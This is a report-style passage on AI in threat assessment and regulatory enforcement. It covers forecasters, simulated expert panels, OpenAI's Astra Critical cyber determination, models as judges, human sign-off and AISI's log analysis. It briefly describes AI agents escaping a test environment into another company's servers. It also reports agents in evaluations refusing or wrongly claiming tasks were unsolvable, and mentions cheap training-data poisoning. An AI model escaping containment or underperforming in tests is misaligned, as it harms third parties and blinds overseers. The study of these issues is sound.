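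Other forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that median forecasts for 2025 were right or fairly close on four benchmarks. On a fifth, the hacking benchmark Cybench, they were 20 points too low. The post suggests that some forecasters reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the existing trend. An error this large matters because SaferAI's cyber models use Cybench to estimate uplift.

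Extrapolating from past trends can also fail. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber task that models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, significantly exceeded that trend. Refitting the curve after each release takes little judgment and could be automated. That would keep the estimate current but would still miss the next acceleration.

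In biology, experts seem to have been wrong mainly about when AI models would gain certain capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median expert estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, rising to 1.5% if models gained those capabilities. Most of the experts expected this to happen between 2030 and 2040, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. If that test measures the capabilities the experts had in mind, an office can discard their dates and keep their conditional estimate of 1.5%.

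### Machine forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, combines dataset questions, which software generates from series such as share prices, with market questions, which come from prediction platforms where people bet or forecast. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that a system from the company Cassi AI ranked first among AI systems in the July 2026 standings. Its accuracy, like that of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions.

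"Indistinguishable" means only that the data cannot exclude equal skill, and the comparison is indirect. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), explains that FRI's first superforecasters and the latest models had no questions in common. FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but FRI lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn of 2026.

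ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current market price with each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by 11 August, 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Much of the skill on these questions may therefore lie in knowing when not to adjust the price, but a threat assessor has no price to start from.

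AI systems have since done well in live competition. On 5 September 2026 an AI for the first time won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a more controlled comparison in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. However, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points. An office that buys machine forecasts needs to see the record of the particular system, because the average bot is much worse than the best.

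*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) explains why its author, a forecaster, no longer thinks that people's hard-to-quantify sense of how things tend to go gives them a lasting advantage over AI. He now believes that people often use judgment in place of analysis that would take too long. An AI agent can do that analysis, and one read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a tournament question. He works with the company that built the agent, but the argument is plausible. If it is right, some of the forecasting work that seems to depend on judgment is actually limited by labor, and AI tools can take it over.

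### Events that have never happened

A forecaster's record on short-term questions is weak evidence of whether they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, the two figures from FRI's survey. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% under the first estimate and 86% under the second, so a decade without one would barely favor the first. It would take about 250 years without one to favor the lower figure by 20 to 1.

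Ordinary scoring also barely reflects the difference. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. After one quiet year, the two analysts' scores differ by about 0.0002. In the earlier ForecastBench standings, superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017, roughly 80 times as much. An analyst could therefore be wrong about the probability of the epidemic by a factor of five and still rank first. For the same reason, neither analyst gets the feedback needed to develop trustworthy intuition.

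Some forecasting skill probably carries over to rare events, since people who check how often similar things have happened and keep their probabilities consistent should do better on those too. But they still have to choose which events count as similar, and a good record does not always show who chooses well. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares participants' answers on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate. This similar accuracy gives no reason to prefer either extinction estimate.

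Language models agree far more than people do on such questions. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of estimates from 1,321 AI researchers ran from 0% to 70%. The models have learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that the risk is 10%. An official who consulted only the models would also not learn how divided the researchers are.

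Threat assessment adds another difficulty because its questions are conditional. An office wants to know how likely an attack is if a developer releases a model, compared with if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test that FRI ran about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show the effect of a release. If developers release only well-safeguarded models, attacks could be rarer after releases even though the releases didn't prevent any.

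### Simulated expert panels

Structured expert panels are the usual way to estimate quantities that nobody can measure. In the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, experts give estimates independently, see an anonymous summary of each other's reasoning, and then revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study typically takes three to four months and that the experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

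SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They covered only one of the study's nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. The scenario had ten factors, and the experts had to estimate each at five levels of AI capability. Each level was defined by the hardest benchmark task an AI could solve. That meant up to 50 estimates per expert in each of two rounds, each with reasons and an uncertainty range.

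For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas with different professional backgrounds. Each persona reasoned through the capability levels before giving an estimate, and one human expert then checked for implausible values. Both human and simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario, which allowed a comparison.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound because the model multiplies its factors. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each half as large, the total is only one-eighth as large. Human experts expected much larger increases in total risk from AI, in some cases by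 more than a factor of ten.

The simulated experts also made errors of logic. They sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, although they knew it could also solve the easier ones. In two scenarios, their estimates implied that the AI of 2025 made attacks less harmful overall, partly because they expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the no-AI baseline, so they excluded the rare, very costly attacks that had raised the baseline average. One human expert also erred, giving a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without having taken the baseline into account.

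Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more thoroughly. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels had estimated the chance that someone could develop malware with an AI's help, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A simulated panel running on GPT-5.1 differed from the first human panel by 5.0 points, and one running on Claude Opus 4.1 differed from it by 12.8. These results are encouraging, but a match with one human panel means less when the other disagreed so much and nobody knows which was closer to the truth.

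Lorenz and Fritz also had the simulated panels predict AI agents' scores on hacking benchmarks, where the true scores were known. The two strongest models were off by about 5 to 6 percentage points on average. However, the panels could see the other agents' scores, so they were mostly inferring a missing score from the rest of the table. When the agent and benchmark names were hidden, the predictions were little better than noise, and on one benchmark the largest errors came when an agent outperformed every agent in the table. Assessors regularly have to evaluate new frontier models that outperform all earlier ones in this way.

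The main advantage of a simulated panel is that an office can run it again. When the simulated experts gave oddly low figures for ransom payments, Lorenz and Fritz read their reasoning. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000, and most panelists had multiplied the two. The question was meant to cover only the size of a payment. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. With human experts, finding and fixing the same misunderstanding could have taken weeks.

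Giving a model different personas adds less variety to its estimates than it first appears to. Estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, but by only 0.5 after the personas saw a summary of each other's views. Estimates from the same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points after that step. An office that wants a second opinion should therefore change the model rather than the persona.

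Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models leave out new kinds of attack and how defenders would respond, and they handle rare, extreme losses poorly. In an online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic argued that experts would give better answers if asked directly about the total risk, especially when they know more about an AI model than its benchmark scores. Krys, one of the SaferAI researchers, replied that breaking the risk into parts shows where experts disagree. He agreed that relying on two benchmarks is probably the method's main limitation. Both may be right, since breaking the risk into parts helps an office see what it is arguing about even if a well-informed expert would give a better total.

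Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) were interested in simulated experts partly because so few people understand both AI and a given danger. Simulated panels remove most of the labor of producing hundreds of estimates. Human experts could then spend their time on the quantities where their estimates differ most from the models'. In SaferAI's study, these were the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage.

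### An estimate that needs a laboratory

Estimates for biological weapons are based on even less evidence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyber panels can use decades of incident data, while biology panels have to reason about attacks that have not occurred. Measuring how much AI helps people with actual laboratory work can replace some of that reasoning.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone on laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. The primary endpoint was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the language model group and 6.6% of the internet group did.

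With groups of about equal size, those percentages correspond to four people and five people. A rough 95% interval for the effect of the language models runs from nine percentage points worse to six points better, so the result is compatible with no effect and also with a model that nearly doubles a novice's chance of success. The language model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, which suggests that the models helped modestly but too few people reached the primary endpoint for the study to detect it.

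The trial would have needed about 630 participants, four times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. More analysis cannot make up for the missing participants. Each one needs laboratory space, materials, supervision and weeks of time, and better software does not make cells grow faster. AI could help to design the trial and analyze the data, but the physical work would still limit how quickly the trial could be done.

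The trial also tested models from mid-2025. Developers had released stronger ones by the time Hong and colleagues published, and the models of late 2026 are stronger still. An assessor can't assume that newer models would also show no effect, and a new trial would probably face the same delay. Keeping a group of trained supervisors and a laboratory ready could shorten the delay, as could using shorter tasks that more novices complete.

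### What weapons designers know

Building a weapon takes knowledge that instructions may not contain, so assessing the threat involves more than asking whether a novice can follow them. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) made this argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drawing on the history of nuclear programs and interviews with designers. Designers used computer codes to predict how a design would behave, but they needed judgment, learned from older colleagues and nuclear tests, to know when to trust the predictions. Several later programs took longer than the original Manhattan Project, even though their members knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

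MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design stopped and the designers retired without successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and building them again would be closer to reinventing than to copying them. The qualification is needed because several states acquired a bomb without much help from the original designers. The need for tacit knowledge made their work slower and less certain, but not impossible.

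The argument applies to assessors as well as to attackers. Someone who has only read about producing a pathogen may overestimate a model because its written protocol looks complete, without noticing the missing step that would stop most people. The same person may underestimate a model by assuming that a lack of tacit knowledge will always stop a novice. A model that can suggest why an experiment failed may supply some of the help that a novice would otherwise get from an experienced colleague. The virology test that o3 passed covered this kind of troubleshooting. The Hong trial suggests that such advice does not guarantee a working result, at least with the models of 2025.

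*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore recommends that panels include biological weapons experts and biodefense practitioners as well as biosecurity experts. Few such people exist, much of what they know is secret, and many who worked in the old weapons programs have retired or died. A simulated weapons expert is no substitute, because its knowledge comes mostly from text and nobody has the record needed to check it. This is probably the most clearly judgment-bound work in threat assessment.

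### Deciding that Astra was Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Reuters reported that OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first at that level. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers, but Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities.

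Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model counted as Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also counted as Critical if it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

More testing could have settled part of this. If Astra had broken into many well-defended systems, the first condition would have been hard to dispute. Failures are much weaker evidence, because a model that fails on 30 randomly chosen systems could still succeed on almost 10% of all such systems, and a better-equipped attacker might get better results from it. Testers could also have used a version trained not to refuse, to find out whether Astra could do the tasks it refused, which OpenAI counted as successes. This work is limited mainly by labor, and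 AI agents could do much of it.

A panel of human experts would have been too slow, since OpenAI had 25 days between its two statements and a typical Delphi study takes at least three months. A simulated panel could have answered within a day, but its estimates are least reliable for models stronger than any it has data on. Neither kind of panel could have determined how many systems count as "many" or how well defended they have to be, because those are choices about the wording of the threshold. The people who wrote it could have made those choices before Astra existed.

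The stricter controls came while OpenAI was still unsure whether Astra had reached the threshold, so a more precise estimate would have mattered mainly if it had shown that Astra was safely below it. Twenty-five days of failed attacks could hardly have shown that. An oversight body that received the August statement would probably have learned more by testing whether the new controls could contain a Critical model and whether customers could get around the limits on Astra's cyber capabilities.

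## Studies of legal judgment in enforcement decisions

An oversight body that suspects a breach has to decide whether to pursue it, what to prove and what to demand from the company. Researchers have compared language models with judges on similar decisions. The results help an oversight body guess how well a model would make these decisions, but the law may still require a person to make them.

### From a suspicion to a court

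No office can pursue every suspicion, so enforcement begins with choosing cases. Staff then assemble evidence, such as logs, internal messages and test results. To decide whether a company breached a legal duty, they divide the duty into its elements (the conditions that must all hold) and check whether the evidence proves each one. Officials then choose a remedy, ranging from a letter to a fine. If the company challenges the decision in court, officials have to defend it with the evidence and reasons they recorded at the time.

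Choosing cases partly involves prediction, and the UK's competition authority has already used AI tools to help it begin investigations. Research on bail, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail, compares people with software on a similar task. The review *Man and machine* (2026) discusses a study in which stricter judges did not concentrate on the defendants an algorithm rated as high risk. The judges seemed to give too much weight to conspicuous facts. But in another study, a risk tool made more mistakes than judges and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail.

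These tools learn from the records of many past defendants. An office that oversees a handful of frontier developers has no comparable record, so the bail results are weak evidence of whether software could choose between two serious cases. Sorting hundreds of complaints is a more realistic use for such software.

### The same appeal for judges and a model

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case came from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Versions of the appeal differed in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's ruling followed precedent. Someone who applied only the law would respond to the precedent and ignore how sympathetic the defendant seemed.

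GPT-4o did this, and so did law students who had taken part in the earlier research. The professional judges did roughly the opposite. But with about 15 judges on each side of a comparison, the margin of error on a difference is around 35 percentage points, so the experiment gives only a vague idea of how much sympathy matters to judges.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge by telling it to consider sympathy and, in another version, to predict how a panel of judges would rule. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary drafted by the language model Claude and lightly edited by Posner and Saran, reports that GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary attributes this to the model's architecture, but an experiment on one model is not enough to support that explanation.

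Their next experiment compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. The case, as described in Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, involved a passenger hurt in a car accident while getting a ride from a friend. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a rule or a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance what counts as a violation, while a standard, such as "reasonable care", leaves more to the person deciding.

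*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports that GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges were inconsistent and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong. But the only question was a narrow, technical one about which state's law applied. Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, but acknowledged that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a standard may be using the discretion it allows.

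Larger experiments had similar results. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rule against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide justly. Asking them to consider sympathy or to predict a judge's decision made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained much more rigid than people.

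In an office that uses such a model, whoever writes the instructions decides much of the outcome. An official who tells the model to "apply the Act" has chosen strictness for every case that follows, perhaps without realizing it.

### Other errors, and how strictness fits among them

The experiments so far used invented or simplified cases, but for *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment and two flawed ones, a rigid one that applied the statute regardless of the circumstances and an ungrounded one that relied on legal grounds the record did not support. The researchers gave models 128 of the cases, along with possible statutes and precedents, and recorded which of the three judgments each model came closest to.

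The table converts their percentages into numbers of cases. A miss is a case in which the model's outcome was closer to one of the flawed judgments than to the court's.

| Model | Misses out of 128 | Rigid | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58 | 19 | 39 |
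| Gemma 4 31B | 84 | 26 | 58 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that commercial models fail by falling back on the statute's default outcome (rigid errors), while open-weight models fail by arguing from unsupported grounds (ungrounded errors). But in their counts, the open-weight models made at least as many rigid errors as the commercial ones, as well as many ungrounded errors. This suggests that ungrounded errors decline faster than rigid ones as models improve, so a larger share of the remaining errors is rigid. Gemini's split of seven to five could easily be due to chance.

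The same thing happened when the researchers ran Qwen3.8-27B with a legal search system. Its misses fell from 58 to 25, but 23 of the 25 were rigid. Their own system had 19 misses, 12 of them rigid. It assigned a separate AI agent to each element of the offence and gave the deciding agent notes on what courts had done in comparable circumstances. Without those notes, its errors shifted toward the statutory default. An office enforcing a law as new as the AI Act has few comparable court decisions to learn from.

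The best models' scores may be inflated. GPT-5.6 gave the exact recorded sentence in 85% of cases, which is surprising because human judges often disagree about sentences. The researchers changed the names and withheld the outcomes, but recordings of all the cases were public, so the model may have recognized some of them.

Models can also have trouble with legal standards. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people about 25 quantities, such as the reasonable number of data breaches at a technology company in a year. The models' answers broadly tracked the human ones but varied less, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as if it were a fixed rule. They also favored the government and corporations more than people did. In a dispute between an oversight body and a developer, the first leaning would favor the oversight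 body and the second the developer, so an office would have to test which is stronger. The models were given no facts about the situation and answered only with numbers, so they might do better with a full case file.

A model that is not swayed by sympathy can still be biased. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models showed less of a halo effect than people, meaning that one good quality had less influence on how they judged the rest. That would be useful in judging a developer with a reputation for being careful. But the models showed a stronger tendency to regard victims as more moral, which could lead them to trust an injured company's account too readily. Some models occasionally refused to answer.

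Models do much worse when they have to write the whole decision. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave several models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Their factual correctness averaged 72%, but the accuracy of their legal reasoning was below 40%. The examiners found "cardinal errors" and said one text looked legitimate until they read it carefully. Another model also graded the answers, but its grades differed substantially from the examiners', so a model grader would not have been a reliable way to catch these errors. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) describes legal writers who do consider language models "good enough" to help judges interpret texts in real cases.

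Drafting an enforcement decision is probably more like the Polish task than like choosing between two states' laws. The 2025 models that took the exam are now old, and newer ones may pass it. Even so, an office could not tell from GPT-5's perfect score on a technical question whether the model could write a decision that would be upheld on appeal.

Some studies that credit models with accuracy have mainly measured their consistency. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases that 123 retired judges had also decided. Every model was closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves were. A consistent model can do this without being accurate. If the judges' average is ten years and a typical judge is two and a half years away from it, a model that always gives eight years is closer than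 the typical judge but still two years too lenient by the judges' own average.

### Whether strictness is a fault in a regulator

Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, defends applying the law strictly by imagining a new nation that could have an AI system as its judge. Textualists hold that judges should apply the words of the law. He argues that predictability is their only real reason for this view, and that the AI would be far more predictable than any existing court. He concludes that a textualist who finds this prospect dystopian must be relying on moral reasons that textualism rules out.

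When an office applies a rule the same way every time, a developer can plan around it and competitors can see that they get equal treatment. Wills also warns that officials who meet the same companies for years may become too deferential. A model that is not swayed by a chief executive's charm would be a useful check on them.

Posner and Saran give the opposite answer. They argue that the "apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome (quoted by Norton and Rapoport, a federal bankruptcy judge and a law professor, in *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, 2025). They also reason that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like the students. That inference is weak, because judges rarely find out whether a lenient ruling turned out well, so their experience lacks the feedback that Kahneman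 and Klein considered necessary for trusting intuition. The students may have been right about this case.

Norton describes how a judge can be both strict and flexible. If the law compels her to set a bad precedent, she will "hold [her] nose and do it", but she may rule from the bench instead of writing an opinion, or add a footnote urging the higher court to reconsider. She also warns lawyers early that they may dislike the result and should settle. A regulator has more discretion than a judge because it can decide whether to bring a case and choose among several remedies.

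Strictness seems most useful for finding a breach, where companies are entitled to a consistent reading of the rules. It does more harm in choosing cases and remedies, where the law deliberately leaves room for discretion. Strictness also differs from severity, since a model that read the AI Act's definition of harm to property strictly could have decided that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside it.

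Consistency also makes a wrong interpretation harder to notice. If ten officials interpret a duty differently, somebody is likely to notice and ask a court or a superior which interpretation is right. If one model makes the same mistake in all ten files, there is no disagreement to prompt that question.

### Decisions the law gives to people

A model's ability to do a task well does not settle whether an office may leave the task to it. In February 2026 a US appeals court commented on a trial judge who had told a newspaper how he used AI in an election case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports that the court quoted a senator's statement that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and added that the public must not get the impression that federal judges outsource their decisions. A more accurate model would not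 remove either concern.

In the European Union, the right to good administration in Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights covers decisions by the AI Office and the Commission. A company has the right to be heard before the authority takes a measure against it, to see its file, and to be given reasons for the decision. The AI Act applies these rights to fines by requiring the Commission to send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply first. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

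None of these provisions mentions software, so an office may use it to prepare a decision. But somebody with the power to decide must consider the company's answer and be able to change the decision because of it. If an official sends out a model's draft, receives the company's reply and has the model write a rebuttal, the company has received a response, but arguably nobody has heard the company. EU data protection law restricts decisions made solely by software, but it protects individual people, not companies such as frontier developers.

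The duty to give reasons is harder to apply to a model than it looks. Posner pointed out in the Chicago lecture that a model's plausible arguments may not be what produced its decision. He acknowledged that the same is true of judges, because the official story of a judgment can differ from how the judge reached it. But writing reasons also tests a decision, since an official who tries to justify a fine may find that the evidence doesn't support it and drop the idea. Katz and Zamir's results fit this, as having to give reasons affected people's decisions and had little effect on the models'. A model can write fluent reasons for either outcome, so an office that leaves the writing to it will have written reasons without this test of its decision.

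Article 41 also requires impartial treatment, which is harder to ensure when the company under investigation makes language models. Since a model may favor its own developer, an office investigating OpenAI should use another company's model. Outsiders may also be able to influence models. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports a speaker's warning, based on work by Google researchers, that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60 by buying expired web domains.

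In late 2024, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted a recommendation on algorithmic tools in regulatory enforcement. The recommendation is not binding, but agencies face firmer limits from statutes that specify who decides and from courts, which can set aside an agency decision that is arbitrary or unexplained.

Accountability is the reason least affected by how good models become. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that every consequential decision about frontier AI needs a named person who can be asked afterwards why they took it. A record of who decided, who objected and what the evidence was makes that person answerable, but they argue that the person is accountable only if the explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction.

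Posner similarly wants a person to flip the coin in close calls "so we can argue about it". He gives up any claim that the person is more accurate, but his position is still reasonable for a large fine, because replacing a model punishes nobody, while a minister or parliament can question and remove an official.

### What a signature adds

The usual way to satisfy these requirements is to have a model prepare the decision and an official sign it. Ben Green, whose survey cast doubt on such policies, proposed requiring an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned form of oversight works.

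A simple calculation shows why that second condition is hard to meet. Suppose a model drafts 100 findings on whether companies met a duty, and ten are wrong. Officials would miss many of the errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. If they did as well as the radiologists who saw wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment, they would correct between two and about five of the ten. But they would also review the 90 correct drafts, and if they wrongly changed five of those, the findings they signed would be no more accurate than the model's drafts, and possibly less.

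A better model makes it harder for the officials' review to improve accuracy. If only two drafts in 100 are wrong, the officials would correct at most one of them on average, and a single mistaken change to the other 98 would cancel the gain. Requiring their signature may then no longer improve accuracy. It can still make someone answerable, but the office should then justify it on that ground instead of presenting it as a quality check.

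Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, a review of 130 studies, also describe reviewers who tire and, as AI output becomes more fluent, begin to approve it without proper scrutiny. They propose taking some decisions away from tired reviewers by setting fixed limits that automatically halt a model's release if it breaches one. This prevents hurried approvals, but it also enforces the limits in cases their drafters did not foresee.

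Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep human sign-off but change the conditions under which it happens. Someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision would challenge it before it takes effect, and the organization would publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. That number is a useful measure of how well sign-off works. If officials have signed 200 drafts without changing any, either the drafts are excellent or the officials are not reading them, and planting errors in some drafts would show which. The proposal draws on fifty older mechanisms, such as second signatures and the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line, but no experiment has tested it on AI-drafted decisions.

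Another remedy is to have officials write down their own view and reasons before they see the model's draft. Katz and Zamir's finding that reasons affect human decisions gives this some support, but their experiments concerned the balance between law and justice. They do not show that writing reasons would help an official notice a wrong date. This remedy also takes time because the official has to read the evidence first, so an office would probably reserve it for decisions that could lead to a formal measure.

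### A late incident report

Suppose a developer's AI agents escape a test environment and enter another company's servers on 1 March. Engineers notice strange traffic that day but don't understand it. An internal audit explains it on 20 March, and the developer reports the incident on 24 March. Something similar happened in 2026. OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorized traffic in May but, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

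The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". Suppose the office's guidance allows five days from when the company becomes aware. The report arrived on the fourth day and was on time if awareness began with the audit, but it was 18 days late if awareness began with the strange traffic.

| Step | What a tool can prepare | What an official decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the case | A list of late reports, with delays and harm | Whether this one deserves months of staff time |
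| Assembling evidence | A timeline from logs and messages, with a source for each entry | Which gaps justify a formal information request |
| Finding a breach | The elements of the duty, matched to the evidence | When the developer became "aware" |
| Choosing a remedy | Past decisions and the range the law allows | What response is proportionate |
| Defending it | A draft, and a check of every citation | Which reasons the office will stand behind |

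Most of the items in the middle column are limited by labor. The timeline might take an analyst two weeks and a model an hour, and the analyst can check any entry by opening the message it cites. The model could also check whether the engineers discussed the traffic between 1 and 20 March. If it found that one of them wrote on 3 March that the agents had probably broken into another company, the extra reading would nearly settle the dispute over awareness, which had looked like a matter of judgment.

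If no such message exists, officials have to consider the deadline's purpose, which is presumably to let the office warn others and limit the damage. Counting from the first odd signal would serve that purpose badly if a developer sees thousands a week, because it would report them all and the office would have to find the serious ones. If the deadline ran only from the end of a full audit, a developer would have a reason to investigate slowly. The office might settle on the day when a competent security team would have understood the traffic. Applying that standard takes someone who knows how such teams work.

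When the Commission sets a fine, it has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so that the fine is proportionate. A first late report from a developer that had warned the affected company on 2 March may deserve a letter. The same delay would look much worse if managers had held back the report until after a product launch. A model can list such facts, but how much each should count is partly a political choice, like how to weigh the harm of a release against the harm of a delay.

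The decision also sets a precedent, which every other developer will read to learn when its own deadline starts to run. The office may therefore pursue a minor case because it raises an important legal question, or settle a serious one because its facts are too unusual to guide other developers. Both choices depend on which cases the office expects in the next few years, and a file about one incident contains little about that.

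The office could still use a model to find where it has discretion. It could run the same file twice, telling the model first to apply the guidance literally and then to serve its purpose. Katz and Zamir's results suggest that the model would follow each instruction to an extreme. If both runs find a breach, the official can probably move on to the remedy. If the results differ over 1 March and 20 March, she knows what to ask the developer at the hearing and which part of the decision to write herself.

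## AI tools in daily use at regulators and evaluators

An office can pursue a breach only after someone notices it. Noticing a breach by an AI agent usually means reading logs, and agents produce far more text than people can read. The public bodies that test frontier models now use language models to search these logs. Other regulators use similar tools to check shopping websites and review drug applications.

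### More logs than people can read

In an early case study, AISI ran nine models ten times on each of 71 hacking tasks, which produced 6,390 logs. Many were longer than 10,000 words. If the logs averaged 10,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,300 hours to read them all, or more than two years of full-time work.

AISI's staff first read a sample of failed runs and then checked what they had noticed with a simple word search and a count of messages. About 30% of one model's logs were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those logs were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It typically typed the apology into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its score therefore partly measured how often it refused, and AISI could not tell whether the model could solve those tasks.

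Some models gave up less openly. In AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they said in some form that the task could not be solved with the information provided. AISI used a language model to label these messages and did not check the labels, so the 30% figure is weaker evidence than the count of refusals.

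Reading logs can also show that a score is too low for reasons other than refusal. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined a test in which agents handle requests from airline customers. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the test to understate leading agents' reliability by nearly 50%, where reliability means solving the same task in all five attempts.

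### Building a scanner

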